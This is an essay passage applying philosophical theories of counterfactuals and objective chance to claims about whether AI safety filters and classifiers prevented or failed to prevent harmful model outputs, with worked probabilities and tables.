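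Hájek gives up the rule, because agglomeration is very plausible and is part of both Stalnaker's and Lewis's logic. Some philosophers instead keep a version of the rule and give up agglomeration. Stalnaker avoids the contradiction because he doesn't need the rule. With supervaluation, each of the 10,000 failure claims is indeterminate, and so is the claim that the filter would have missed at least one. This is consistent, but it seems odd to give the same verdict to the claim that the filter would have missed at least one, which has a chance of 0.999955, and the claim that it would have missed none, which has a chance of 0.000045.

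### Does "might not" contradict "would"?

The argument about 10,000 requests shows that a high chance doesn't guarantee a true counterfactual, but not that every counterfactual with some chance of going the other way is false. To reach that stronger conclusion, Hájek relies heavily on the claim that "might not" contradicts "would", which some philosophers reject.

Keith DeRose, following Stalnaker, reads "it might have refused" as "for all I know, it would have refused". On this reading, saying "it would have complied, but it might have refused" is like saying "it's raining, but I don't believe it's raining". Both parts could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert them together, because the speaker would be claiming something and then admitting to not knowing it.

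Hájek replies that this gets the meaning of "might" wrong. Someone who knows that the model's answer is a matter of chance thinks nothing settled what it would have done. They still say that it might have refused, but they don't think that, for all they know, it would have. He also thinks DeRose's explanation would stop us from asserting almost any ordinary counterfactual, because it assumes that we may assert only what we know and that a true "might not" means we don't know the "would". People assert such counterfactuals all the time, and usually nobody objects.

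Kocurek has a better argument against the contradiction. We should be almost certain that if someone tossed a fair coin a billion times, it would land heads at least once. We should also be certain that it could fail to, since a billion tails in a row is possible. If the two statements contradicted each other, it would be irrational to be so confident of both. Similarly, if the filter had been off and someone had sent our model the request fifty times in independent runs, the chance that it would have refused every time is about 2 in 100 million. It seems right to be nearly certain that the model would have complied at least once while admitting that it might not have.

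Kocurek concludes that counterfactuals about chance are unsettled rather than false, like statements about how a coin tossed tomorrow will land. A "would" counterfactual and the corresponding "might not" counterfactual can both be true, but they can't both be settled. Hájek sees a difference, because tomorrow's coin will land and the untossed coin never will. Kocurek accepts this difference but doubts that it makes the counterfactual false.

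He also shows that one common way of stating Hájek's argument leads to absurd results. Schwarz, in *Kocurek on chance and would*, explains the problem using a coin, but it also arises for a filter. The sentence "if the filter had been on and had blocked the request, there would have been a chance of a miss" seems true, because the verdict was a matter of chance. If a chance of a miss means that the filter might have missed, and this contradicts "it would have blocked the request", we get the absurd result that a filter that had been on and had blocked the request would not necessarily have blocked it.

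Schwarz suggests that Hájek should start from the actual chance of a miss, given the "if" part of the counterfactual. This chance is 0.001 given only that the filter is on, and Hájek's argument still works. If we add that the filter blocks the request, the chance is zero, so the absurd result disappears. The repair doesn't answer Kocurek's point about the billion tosses, which seems to me more serious.

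### Knowledge of the future

Another objection concerns what we would have to give up if Hájek were right. Boylan, in *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism*, argues that we would lose most of our knowledge of the future. One of his examples is a man who leaves the office at 5 and takes one of two routes home. Both take 30 minutes, and he hasn't decided between them. Ordinarily we would say he knows that he will be home at 5.30. The argument then goes as follows:

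1. If he knows that he will be home at 5.30, he also knows something weaker: either he won't take route A, or he will be home at 5.30.
2. For all he knows, he will take route A. So he also knows that if he takes route A, he will be home at 5.30.
3. There is a small chance that he will take route A and be late. If chance makes "if" statements about the future false, as Hájek thinks it does with counterfactuals, then the statement in step 2 is false.
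4. Nobody can know something false, so he didn't know that he would be home at 5.30.

Hájek could reply that chance undermines "would" but not "will". But "if you drop the plate, it will smash, though there's a chance it won't" sounds as bad as the version with "would", and Boylan asks why the same evidence should count in one case and not the other. He also points out that it is odd to say "I know the plate will smash if you drop it, but I don't know whether it would smash if you were to drop it".

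This link between "will" and "would" has exceptions. Suppose a detective knows that either the butler or the gardener will try to murder the Count, but not which. She knows that if the butler doesn't try, the gardener will, but since the two aren't working together, she doesn't know that the gardener would try if the butler didn't. Similarly, the log file that shows only that some safeguard stopped a request doesn't show whether another would have stopped it if that one had failed. Boylan therefore limits the link to cases where the connection is more than a matter of evidence, as it is with the plate.

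In *A Direct Argument from Counterfactual Skepticism to Future Skepticism*, Li tries to reach the same conclusion from Hájek's principle alone. The proof uses counterfactuals such as "if the match lit and there was a chance that it wouldn't, it would light". These have the same form as the example in which the filter had been on and had blocked the request, so Schwarz's repair seems to stop the proof. Boylan's argument doesn't depend on counterfactuals of this form and is harder to avoid.

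How much this matters depends on the example. It is hard to accept that nobody knows a falling plate will smash, but much easier to accept that an operator doesn't know whether a filter with a measured miss rate will block the next request, since a careful operator wouldn't claim to know that. And nobody thinks we can know in advance that a model will comply when the chance is only 0.3. Boylan's objection may therefore save some failure claims about very reliable filters, but it doesn't support the prevention claim in our example.

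### False but assertable

Hájek doesn't want people to stop using counterfactuals. He thinks a false one can still be assertable, meaning reasonable to say, if a closely related statement about chance is true. "If I jumped, I would come down" is false, but "if I jumped, I would very probably come down" is true, and in ordinary conversation the difference rarely matters. He compares it to a rounding error. How high the chance must be for the counterfactual to be assertable may depend on the context.

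On this view, the failure claim about the filter that misses one request in a thousand is false but usually assertable. For the 0.9 filter from our main example, whether the failure claim is assertable depends on how much precision the occasion requires. The prevention claim is not assertable at all, because the related true statement is that the model would have had a 0.3 chance of complying, and 0.3 is too low to round up to certainty.

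Rounding is also less acceptable when a theory depends on the exact truth of a counterfactual. Suppose "the filter prevented the harm" means that the harm would have occurred without the filter. If Hájek is right, a filter in front of a model that complies by chance has never prevented anything, even if the model complies 99.9% of the time. Hájek would blame the definition, because he thinks that causes still exist and that a philosophical analysis is probably wrong if it makes causation depend on counterfactuals that turn out to be false.

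The table gives the verdicts on the assumption that the outcomes are matters of strict chance.

| Claim | Stalnaker, with supervaluation | Lewis | Hájek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter, the model would have complied (chance 0.3) | Indeterminate | False | False and not assertable |
| Without the filter, the model would have refused (chance 0.7) | Indeterminate | False | False |
| Either it would have complied or it would have refused | True | False | False |
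| With the filter on, it would have blocked this request (chance 0.999) | Indeterminate | False | False but usually assertable |
| Asked for a pancake recipe, the model would not have written malware | True if quasi-miracles are distant, otherwise indeterminate | True | False but assertable |

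## Three ways to keep such claims true, and one way to restate them

Stalnaker, Lewis and Hájek all deny that "the filter would have blocked the request" is true when the filter had a 0.999 chance of blocking it. Several philosophers have therefore looked for a theory that allows a "would" claim to be true even though things might have gone differently.

### Facts about chances nobody took

One option is to say there is a fact about what the model would have done. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, argues for such facts and calls them counterfacts. They are primitive, meaning that nothing more basic explains them. Two worlds could contain the same request, model and block, match in every other ordinary respect, and still differ in whether the model would have complied. We could not tell from any log or experiment which world is ours.

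John Hawthorne, Richard Bradley, Sarah Moss and Moritz Schulz have defended related views. Followers of the sixteenth-century theologian Luis de Molina held a much older version, in which God knows what each person would freely do in any situation.

Stefánsson uses a formal model, developed by Bradley, that describes reality with pairs of worlds. The first world in a pair is what actually happens, and the second is what would have happened if some condition had held. Let w be the actual world, in which the filter blocks our request. Let c be a world in which the filter is off and the model complies, and r one in which the filter is off and the model refuses. The possibilities are then

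(w, c) and (w, r)

The claim "the model would have complied" is true if the correct pair is (w, c) and false if it is (w, r). A counterfact determines whether c or r belongs in the pair, so it no longer matters that they are equally close to the actual world.

So one of the twins who argue about the untossed coin is right, although neither has any evidence. Stefánsson compares this with an argument over whether they are brains in a vat. No observation could settle that argument, but one of them must be right. He adds that people often say "I don't know what would have happened", which suggests they think there is something to know.

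A claim that is either true or false can have a probability in the ordinary way. Stefánsson assigns it with a rule that goes back to the philosopher Brian Skyrms: a person's confidence in a counterfactual should equal the chance they expect the outcome to have had. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the possible values of the model's chance of complying with the filter off, then

confidence that it would have complied = Σ (confidence that the chance is xᵢ) × xᵢ

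Someone who is sure that the chance was 0.3 should have a confidence of 0.3 in the counterfactual. So should someone who thinks 0.1 and 0.5 are equally likely, since 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3. Tests that measure the chance are therefore evidence about the counterfactual, even though nobody can observe what would have happened.

This also solves the puzzle about the 10,000 harmful requests that arrived while the filter was off. We should have 0.999 confidence in each failure claim, but only 0.000045 confidence that the filter would have blocked every request. These are consistent because about ten of the failure claims are probably false, though we can't tell which.

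Hájek rejects counterfacts, objecting that they add an enormous number of facts to the world, roughly one for every condition that could follow the word "if". He also thinks people accept "either it would have complied or it would have refused" because they confuse it with the weaker claim that in each of the closest worlds where the filter is off, the model does one or the other. The weaker claim is true even if the model complies in some of those worlds and refuses in others.

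His other main complaint is that counterfacts lead to a scepticism worse than his own. If counterfacts don't depend on anything observable, the model could have had a 0.3 chance of complying with each of 900 blocked requests while the counterfacts made it true that it would have complied with all 900. We therefore need a reason to expect the counterfacts to match the chances. Stefánsson can derive the match from further assumptions about rational confidence, but he admits that this explanation may be unsatisfying.

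He also accepts that there must be a fact about how a condition would have come about. "If the filter had been off" could mean an outage or an engineer's decision, and on his view exactly one of these would have happened. In his defence, every reply to Hájek has some odd consequence, and on some interpretations quantum mechanics already requires irreducible facts about what is possible. But counterfacts give an evaluator nothing new to measure, since all the evidence about them is evidence about chances.

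### When is a chance high enough?

A less extravagant way to make failure claims true is to lower the standard for their truth. Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, proposes that "if A had been the case, B would have been the case" is true when the conditional chance of B given A is very high. He offers this as an account of what counterfactuals ought to mean, and doesn't claim that ordinary speakers have chances in mind.

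The textbook definition of conditional chance doesn't work here:

chance of B given A = chance of (A and B) / chance of A

Once the filter has blocked the request, the chance that it was off at that moment is zero. The chance of harm given that the filter was off is usually defined by dividing by that chance, and we can't divide by zero. Leitgeb therefore treats conditional chance as basic instead of defining it by division. For example, he didn't play darts against his brother yesterday, but because they are equally good, his chance of winning if they had played is still about a half.

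"Very high" can mean exactly 1 or close to 1, with no sharp boundary for what counts as close. Leitgeb also defines approximate truth, which only requires the chance to reach a fixed threshold above one half. The table applies two such thresholds to our examples.

| Claim | Chance | True if the chance must be exactly 1 | Approximately true at a threshold of 0.8 | Approximately true at a threshold of 0.99 |
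|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter, the model would have complied | 0.3 | No | No | No |
| The main example's filter would have blocked the request | 0.9 | No | Yes | No |
| The more reliable filter would have blocked the request | 0.999 | No | Yes | Yes |

The prevention claim is not approximately true at any permitted threshold, because 0.3 is below one half. The opposite claim, that the model would have refused, is approximately true at any threshold up to 0.7.

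At a threshold of 0.99, each of the 10,000 failure claims is approximately true, but their conjunction, that the filter would have blocked every request, is not. Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part B*, accepts that agglomeration, the inference from separate claims to their conjunction, fails for approximate truth. He compares this with science, where a conclusion drawn from two approximately correct equations can contain the errors of both.

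A rule from the logician Ernest Adams, which Leitgeb uses, limits how fast the errors grow. The uncertainty of a counterfactual is 1 minus its conditional chance, and the uncertainty of a valid conclusion is never greater than the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. With the more reliable filter, ten failure claims together have an uncertainty of at most 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, so their combination still reaches the 0.99 threshold. For 100 claims the limit is 0.1, and for 1,000 it is 1, which guarantees nothing. The rule doesn't assume that the misses are independent, so it still applies if one disguise gets several requests past the filter.

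Leitgeb keeps agglomeration for truth in the full sense, so he can't count all 10,000 claims as true. He suggests that this matters less than it seems, because everyday events such as a plate falling may have no exact chance, in which case "close to 1" is as precise as anyone can be. That reply doesn't help much with filters, because developers measure and publish a filter's miss rate, which makes the filter much more like a lottery with a known number of tickets than like a falling plate.

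In *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities*, Hájek (2014) objects that "would" and "would very probably" mean different things. Suppose a doctor says, "If you took this pill, you would survive", and the patient takes it and dies. The family has more reason to complain than if the doctor had said "you would very probably survive". A customer could make the same complaint about a company that promised its filter would block malware requests if one got through.

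Leitgeb's theory can count "if someone sent this request, the filter would block it" as true before anyone sends the request, because the chance of a block is 0.999. Oddly, the claim can have been true even if someone then sends the request and the filter misses it. Leitgeb accepts that true counterfactuals can have such exceptions, but to Hájek this looks like an ordinary false claim.

Hájek also doubts that a high chance is a kind of approximate truth. "Light travels at 300,000 kilometres per second" is approximately true because the real speed is close to that number. If a filter had a 0.999 chance of blocking a request but let it through, the filter didn't approximately block it, and the user may now have working malware. This objection seems right to me, but Leitgeb's thresholds can still serve as a convention for when people may leave the chance out of a claim.

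### What a conversation can leave out

According to Hájek, Leitgeb has since proposed a version that uses a numerical threshold and keeps agglomeration by making the truth of a counterfactual depend heavily on context. Other philosophers use context without tying truth to high chance. When someone says a plate would have fallen if you had dropped it, nobody is thinking about the tiny quantum chance that it would have flown sideways. That possibility doesn't count against the claim until somebody brings it up.

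Contextualists disagree about what happens then. According to Stefánsson, the philosopher Karen Lewis thinks that mentioning the possibility can change the claim's meaning or truth value. Stefánsson thinks it only changes whether people may assert the claim. In his view, we should assert only what we know, and knowledge requires confidence above some threshold close to 1. Talk of strange possibilities raises that threshold, so a speaker who knew that the plate would have fallen may no longer count as knowing it.

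Stefánsson points out that it would be a mistake to ignore every small chance. For each point on the floor, the chance that the middle of the plate would have landed exactly there is tiny. If we ignored all these chances and combined the results, we would conclude that the plate wouldn't have landed anywhere. A contextualist can reply that combining claims in this way, called agglomeration, works only within a single context. When we discuss one request, we may ignore the chance that the filter misses it, but when we discuss all 10,000 requests, the misses become relevant.

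It seems that people can't set aside a filter's known error rate when they are discussing that rate. Stefánsson says that nobody can justifiably ignore a possibility while acknowledging it, and anyone who reports a miss rate acknowledges that the filter can miss. If a filter misses only one request in a thousand, an engineer may tell a colleague over lunch that it would have caught a particular request. The same claim is out of place in an evaluation meant to measure how often the filter fails.

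OpenAI's claim that its safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident has the same problem. The company's technical report says only that the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, so readers can't treat a missed action as too remote a possibility to consider.

A related proposal is that counterfactuals contain an unspoken "other things being equal". On this view, "if the match were struck, it would light" means that it would light unless something unusual interfered. Leitgeb builds this tolerance for exceptions into his theory. For a filter, the clause could reasonably exclude a power cut or a corrupted file. It is much harder to see how it could exclude ordinary misses, because a filter that misses one request in ten is working normally when it misses. The clause doesn't help the prevention claim in our example either, because it would have to exclude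 a refusal, which was more likely than compliance.

Letting context decide whether the claim is true also makes its truth too easy to change. Suppose an injured person tells a court that the filter would have blocked the request, and the defendant replies that it misses one in a thousand. If mentioning the misses makes the claim false, the defendant has won the point without giving the court any new evidence. Stefánsson's version avoids this because mentioning the misses doesn't change the claim's truth value, but the injured person still can't properly assert the claim.

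### Putting the chance into the sentence

People can avoid most of these problems by saying something slightly different: "Without the filter, there would have been a 30% chance of a harmful answer."

On Lewis's theory, it is true that if the filter had been off, there would have been a 30% chance that the model complied. The model's answer varies across the closest worlds in which the filter is off, but in all of them the model has a 30% chance of complying when the request arrives. Stalnaker's theory gives the same result whichever of those worlds is selected. Hájek accepts such sentences too, because they are compatible with "the model might have refused".

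The "if" part has to describe the set-up, not the outcome. Leitgeb shows why with a fair die. We might say that if it had landed on 1, 2, 3 or 4, the probability of a 1 would be a quarter, and we might say the same about 1, 4, 5 or 6. A standard rule for conditionals is that if two conditions each lead to the same result, so does "one or the other". Together, the two lists cover every side of the die, so the rule implies that the probability of a 1 would be a quarter whatever happened, when it is a sixth. The mistake is to treat a probability given partial information about the result as the chance the die had before the throw. "If the filter had been off" avoids this mistake because it doesn't describe the model's answer.

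If a pseudo-random generator picks the tokens, we can read the 30% as the share of possible seeds that lead to compliance. Leitgeb mentions a similar idea from the philosopher Barry Loewer, who derives objective probabilities from the many microscopic states that fit the same large-scale description of the world.

The restatement differs from "there is a 30% probability that the model would have complied", though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose model X has a 0.3 chance of complying each time it receives our request. Model Y either always complies with it or always refuses, and an evaluator who hasn't tested Y is 30% confident that it always complies.

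| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| "There would have been a 30% chance of compliance" | True | False, since the chance was 0 or 1 |
| Probability that "it would have complied" is true, for Stefánsson | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Probability that "it would have complied" is true, for Lewis, Hájek or Leitgeb | 0 | 0.3 |

The evaluator can tell the models apart by sending the request 20 times without the filter, since the probability that Model X responds the same way every time is only about 0.0008 (0.7²⁰ + 0.3²⁰).

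Leitgeb distinguishes the probability that a counterfactual is true from how acceptable it is. For him, the first is the probability that the chance was very high, and the second equals the expected chance. For Model X, the first is 0 and the second is 0.3, which is how he reconciles the zero with the answer most people would give.

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington keeps only the second number. She thinks counterfactuals have probabilities but are neither true nor false. Hájek replies that a probability is normally the probability of being true, and asks how anyone could settle a bet on a claim that is neither. A bet that the model would have complied with our blocked request could never pay out, but testers could settle a bet that its chance of complying was close to 0.3 by running the model repeatedly and counting how often it complies.

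### When someone wants yes or no

The restatement gives a court a probability, but the court needs to decide whether the filter would have prevented one person's injury. Civil courts often decide such questions by what is more likely than not, so the injured person would win if the filter had a 0.9 chance of blocking the request. If a hundred people suffered the same injury while the filter was off, all hundred would win, even though we would expect the filter to have missed about ten of the requests.

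Courts also make mistakes of this kind under ordinary uncertainty, but there they can hope for better evidence, such as a witness who saw how the coin landed. If the model or the filter never ran and its behaviour was a matter of chance, no investigation could discover what it would have done, even if Stefánsson is right that each case has a definite answer. A court may still have good reasons to order payment, but it can't claim to have identified the people whom the filter would have saved.

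Incident reports have less reason to be limited to yes or no. If reporters must answer yes or no to whether harm would have occurred without the filter, a careful reporter who picks the likelier answer writes "no" whether the model's chance of complying was 0.01 or 0.49. Adding fields for the estimated chance and the number of test runs behind it would preserve the difference.

### Which disputes change the numbers

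Everyone discussed here can agree on the chances in our example, with and without the filter. They disagree about what else is true given those chances, so an evaluator who reports the chances doesn't have to choose between their theories.

The choice does matter to an evaluator who counts true counterfactuals. Suppose a report's "number of blocks that prevented harm" counts the blocks for which the prevention claim is true. For the 900 blocks in our example, Stefánsson would expect about 270. Lewis, Hájek and Leitgeb would say zero, and Stalnaker would say that none of the claims is definitely true. On Leitgeb's account, such counts can also change sharply with the threshold. If 1,000 requests led to harm while the filter was off, all 1,000 failure claims are approximately true at a threshold of 0.8 and none is at 0.95, although the expected number of blocks is 900 in both cases.

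Other disagreements affect the chances themselves. One is whether a model behaves like X or like Y, which repeated runs can show. Another is what "without the filter" means. A developer who had never built the filter might have trained the model to refuse more often, and its chance of complying would then have been lower than 0.3.

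## What stays the same when the filter is taken away

The 0.3 in our example is based on the assumption that the model hadn't yet answered when the filter blocked the request. A filter that reads finished answers acts after the model has either refused or complied. To work out what would have happened without that filter, we have to decide which events to keep as they were and which to let happen again. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly using the example of a bet on a coin toss.

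### Morgenbesser's coin

In an example from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, someone tosses a coin whose outcome is strictly a matter of chance. While it is in the air, a man called Lucky bets on tails. It lands heads and he loses. "If Lucky had bet on heads, he would have won" seems obviously true. Unlike the coin that Tweedledum and Tweedledee argued about, this one landed, and Lucky's bet had no effect on which side came up.

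Lewis's theory has trouble with this. If approximate resemblance to the actual world doesn't count, as we assumed earlier, worlds with heads and worlds with tails are equally close, and the claim about Lucky is false. Lewis left open whether such resemblance should count a little, and gave Morgenbesser's coin as a reason. But Schaffer (2004) points out in *Counterfactuals, causal independence and conceptual circularity* that giving it a little weight wouldn't reliably help. A world with heads preserves the result of the toss, but a world with tails preserves Lucky's loss, which might have had more consequences.

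Schaffer solves this by counting resemblance only in facts that are causally independent of the imagined change. The bet affected whether Lucky lost but not how the coin landed, so we keep the heads but not the loss. If we instead imagine that Lucky swatted the coin in mid-air, the result of the toss depends on the change, so we can say only that he might have won.

Edgington (2008), in her presidential address *Counterfactuals*, has a similar principle for probabilities. Let A be the imagined change, C the outcome, and F any later facts that are causally independent of A but affect C. Then, roughly,

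confidence that C would have happened = chance of C given A and F

The chance is the one that existed when A could still have happened. In Edgington's example, a traveller's car breaks down and she misses her flight. She tells the mechanic that if she had caught it, she would be halfway to Paris. He has heard on the radio that the plane crashed, and replies that she would be dead. The crash was very unlikely beforehand and had nothing to do with who was on board, but the mechanic seems to be right. Edgington thinks we use hindsight this way because it helps us draw correct conclusions. For example, a friend who is surprised to see the traveller alive can infer that she missed the plane.

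But we can't keep every later fact the same. *Morgenbesser's Coin and Counterfactuals with True Components* (2009) discusses an example from the philosopher Pavel Tichý, in which Fred always takes his hat when it rains and takes it half the time when it is fine. Today it is raining and he has his hat. It doesn't follow that he would have taken it in fine weather, because the rain is why he has it. Likewise, the user received no harmful answer because the filter blocked the request, so we can't assume that the user would have received none without the filter.

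### Objections to keeping the toss

Michael Slote, who first reported Morgenbesser's example, suspected that the claim about Lucky was false, because the coin might have landed differently if he had bet differently. Phillips (2007), in *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism*, defends this view with a poker game. Doyle folds with the three and five of clubs, and the next cards are the ace, two and four of clubs, which would have given him an unbeatable hand. If the cards came from a shuffled deck, he is right to think he would have won. Phillips says that Doyle would be wrong if a machine generated the cards by strict chance, at a fixed time that didn't depend on the betting. Keeping all the causes the same would then preserve only the probabilities of the cards, and we overlook this because we are used to a world in which the same causes give the same results.

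Edgington pointed out that this view has an odd consequence, which Phillips accepts. Suppose your rival wins a lottery drawn by strict chance. The view implies that your rival would very probably have lost if you had scratched your nose a minute earlier.

Ahmed, in *Out of the Closet*, replies that the ordinary intuition doesn't depend on determinism. Ahmed argues that Doyle's folding was causally irrelevant to the cards, so it made no difference to them, and so the same cards would have come up without it. Loewenstein, in *Morgenbesser's Coin*, rejects the last step. When we imagine a different course of events, a chance process has to run again, and it can come out differently even though nobody interfered with it.

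Ahmed also argues that Phillips's approach leads to bad reasoning about evidence. Suppose an earthquake with a prior chance of 1% has occurred, and we want to know whether an unrelated volcano had erupted before it. If our confidence in a counterfactual must match the earlier chance, we should be 99% confident that if the volcano had erupted, the earthquake would not have occurred. Since it did occur, we should be about 99% confident that the volcano didn't erupt. But we should also be 99% confident that if the volcano had not erupted, the earthquake would not have occurred, and so about 99% confident that the volcano did erupt. This is a serious problem for Phillips's theory, but not for someone who follows Lewis and says that both counterfactuals are false.

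Loewenstein's main objection is about who tosses the coin. In her example, pressing a button makes a machine fire a photon at two slits, and the slit it enters determines heads or tails. Susan presses the button and gets heads. The claim "If Lucky had pressed the button instead, it would have landed heads" seems false. But the chance of heads is one half whoever presses the button, so Loewenstein argues that the result is causally independent of who pressed it. The principle would then hold the result fixed at heads and wrongly make the claim true.

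The philosopher Jonathan Bennett avoids this with a version of the principle that keeps an outcome only if it would have come about through the same causal chain. If Lucky had changed his bet, Susan's press would still have led to the toss, so we keep the result. If Lucky had pressed the button himself, he would have started a new chain, so the coin could have landed either way. Loewenstein calls this ad hoc, because nothing in either chain determines whether the coin lands heads or tails.

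Goodsell (2021) raises a different kind of objection in *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin*. In the example, infinitely many separate coins all happen to land heads. A pattern is normal if it has infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails. According to the principle, if all the coins except one had landed in a normal pattern, that one would still have landed heads. But a single coin can't affect whether the pattern is normal, so the other coins land in a normal pattern exactly when all the coins do. Assuming equivalent suppositions have the same consequences, this coin would also have landed heads if all the coins had landed in a normal pattern. The same goes for every coin, so they would all have landed heads, which isn't a normal pattern.

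Some philosophers avoid the contradiction by denying that equivalent suppositions always have the same consequences. I also find it hard to give up a clear judgment about one bet because of a puzzle that involves infinitely many coins, though Goodsell argues that the two cases are the same kind.

Bennett's version seems to me most useful for filters because it separates an event that happened from a new event of the same type. None of these philosophers discusses AI filters, so the application below is my own.

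### Before, during or after the answer

Suppose a filter reads the model's finished answer, finds working malware and blocks it. If we imagine the filter letting this answer through, events can stay as they actually were until after the model has finished. Even Phillips and Loewenstein can therefore agree that the answer would have been the same. "Without the filter, the user would have received this answer" is about as determinate as "if you had let go of the plate, it would have fallen". The connection might have failed before the user received the malware, but that kind of doubt affects almost any claim about what would have happened.

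If the filter blocks the request before the model runs, the model produces no answer that could stay the same without the filter. The request, the model and its settings stay the same, but they give only a 0.3 chance of compliance. Morgenbesser's principle doesn't apply, because it covers coins that someone has already tossed, and here the model never ran.

The filter's position affects the numbers in our example. Suppose we move it behind the model, where it blocks 90% of harmful answers and lets every refusal through. We again send 1,000 requests and use the expected numbers.

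| | Filter before the model | Filter after the model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the model answers or refuses | 100 | 1,000 |
| Blocks | 900 | 270 |
| Harmful answers delivered | 30 | 30 |
| Blocks that stopped an existing harmful answer | 0 | 270 |

Both systems deliver the same number of harmful answers. When the filter screens the model's answers, each of the 270 blocks prevents a harmful answer, and the operator can point to the malware it stopped. If the filter screens requests before they reach the model, there may be no fact about which of the 900 blocked requests would have produced harmful answers.

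The relevant fact is whether the model had produced an answer by the time the filter acted, not which text the filter read. An input filter that runs alongside the model, as in OpenAI's toolkit for agents, may block a request after the model has finished a harmful answer. If the service then deletes the answer, as AWS does, nobody can check the claim that the filter prevented harm, but the claim is still true or false.

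A filter that interrupts the model leaves part of an answer. We keep the words the model had written and treat the rest as open. The relevant number is therefore no longer 0.3 but

chance that the complete answer is harmful, given the first k tokens

This chance starts at 0.3 when k is 0 and reaches 0 or 1 once the answer is complete. Suppose the model has written "Sure, here is the program" and 95% of the answers that begin this way turn out harmful. The claim that the filter prevented harm then has much better support than before the model began, although the model might still have changed course. If the filter interrupts only after the model has written a complete working program, the harmful part already exists, and what the model would have written next hardly matters.

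In failure claims, the open event is instead the filter's verdict. If harm occurred while an output filter was off, the model's answer exists but the filter never judged it. A fixed classifier would give the same verdict whenever it read that answer, so the operator can run it now and find out. If the filter's verdicts vary by chance, the missing verdict is like the result of a coin toss that never happened. The same is true if the filter missed the answer and someone claims that a second check would have caught it. The second check would have been a new event, so we can't infer its result from the first.

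### When the filter let the request through

In our example, the claim that the filter made no difference was certain if we kept the model's answer, but had a probability of only 0.3 if we let the model answer again.

If the filter reads finished answers, the answer should clearly stay the same when we imagine the filter gone, since the model wrote it before the filter checked it. An input filter runs before the model, but if it passes the text on unchanged, it resembles Lucky's bet. The filter was present and could have mattered, but it seems to have had no effect on what the model did next. On Schaffer's or Bennett's principle, the model would still have complied, and the no-difference claim is true. Phillips and Loewenstein would say only that it might have complied. Fernandes (2024), in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, proposes rewinding the world to a time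 when the imagined change was still reasonably probable and using the probabilities from that point. If that time was before the model ran, this also seems to give 0.3.

The comparison with Lucky's bet assumes that the filter had no effect on the answer. But an input filter takes time, perhaps a fifth of a second. Without it, the model would have started earlier, perhaps with different rounding errors or a different random draw.

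The same difficulty arises for the coin. Schaffer admits that a spoken bet slightly disturbs the air, and therefore the coin's path, and that people tend to change their minds about Lucky once they think about this. Phillips avoids the problem by having his machine generate the cards at a fixed time. In the comments on *Lewis on Counterfactuals, Similarity, and Morgenbesser's Coin*, one reader says he would still accept the claim if his breath had affected the coin. The blogger replies that the claim no longer seems true if the way you bet determines how the coin lands.

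Whether the model's answer would stay the same without the filter depends on how the server gets its random numbers. If the server calculates the seed from the request, the filter's delay doesn't affect the seed, and only rounding could change the answer. If it draws a new seed when the model starts, removing the filter also replaces the draw. Bennett's principle then no longer supports holding the answer fixed, because an earlier draw would have been a different event, like Lucky pressing the button instead of Susan. The probability of the no-difference claim goes back to 0.3.

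Whether the model answers again when the filter is removed affects which users get harmful answers, but not the expected total. In our example, the input filter passes 100 of 1,000 requests, and the model complies with 30 and refuses 70. If the model answers all 100 again, we expect it to comply with 9 of the 30 and 21 of the 70. The total is still 30 harmful answers, but 21 of them go to people the model refused the first time.

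I think the delay should count if the question is literally about deleting the filter from the system. But people who ask whether a filter made a difference usually mean whether its checking did, and a delay is as likely to turn a refusal into a harmful answer as the reverse. It would be strange for a developer to claim credit for a refusal that happened because the filter slowed the server down. We can leave the delay out by asking what would have happened if we had replaced the filter with a step that took just as long but did nothing. The answer then stays the same, at least for those who accept Morgenbesser's intuition.

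"Keep the random events the same" is too imprecise to settle this. *Counterfactuals thick and thin*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of guessing heads when a coin lands tails. If we keep the coin's result and change your guess to tails, you are right. If we instead keep the fact that your guess and the coin differed, changing your guess also changes the coin, and you are wrong again. We need to know what causes what to see that we should keep the coin's result, and formal causal models make that choice explicit by writing this knowledge as equations. With a filter, we could keep either the model's actual answer or the number that the random number generator would have produced a fifth of a second earlier, and the two can give opposite results.

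### Four meanings of "without this classifier"

So far, "without the filter" has mostly meant that the filter is missing for one request, but the same words can describe much larger changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example from W. V. Quine. If Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? The bomb seems right if we are discussing his brutality, and catapults if we are discussing the weapons he knew. Edgington points out that every theory of counterfactuals has to say what we hold constant, whether it concerns their truth or their probability.

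Suppose a man asks a chatbot for malware, and the model has the usual 0.3 chance of complying each time he asks. The model writes a working program, but a classifier that reads finished answers blocks it. The man doesn't try again because he is afraid the company will close his account. Someone at the company says, "Without this classifier, he would have got the program." This could mean at least four things.

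The classifier was off for this request. The model had already written the program, so the man would have received it, and the claim is true.

**If the product had never had the classifier, and users hadn't known that,** months of traffic would have gone differently before the man sent his request, so the model would almost certainly have used a different seed. If he had still asked once, he would have had a 0.3 chance of getting a working program. The claim is therefore no longer determinately true, even though the log contains the program.

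Suppose that without this filter, the company would have kept an older keyword filter that always blocks this wording before it reaches the model. The man would then have got nothing from the model, so the claim that the harm would still have happened is false.

**If users had known that there was no classifier**, the man might have kept trying, because he would not have feared losing his account. If he had been willing to send the request ten times, and the runs were independent, he would have got a program with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. The claim is very likely to be right if we count any working program, but that program would probably not have been the one in the log.

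| "Without this classifier" means | Would he have got a working program? |
|---|---|
| Off for this request | Yes |
| Never in the product, unknown to users | A 0.3 chance |
| Replaced by the older filter | No |
| Known to be absent, with up to ten tries | A 0.97 chance |

These answers don't contradict one another, because adding a detail to the "if" part of a counterfactual can change whether it is true. A match would have lit if someone had struck it, but not if they had struck it in a room without oxygen.

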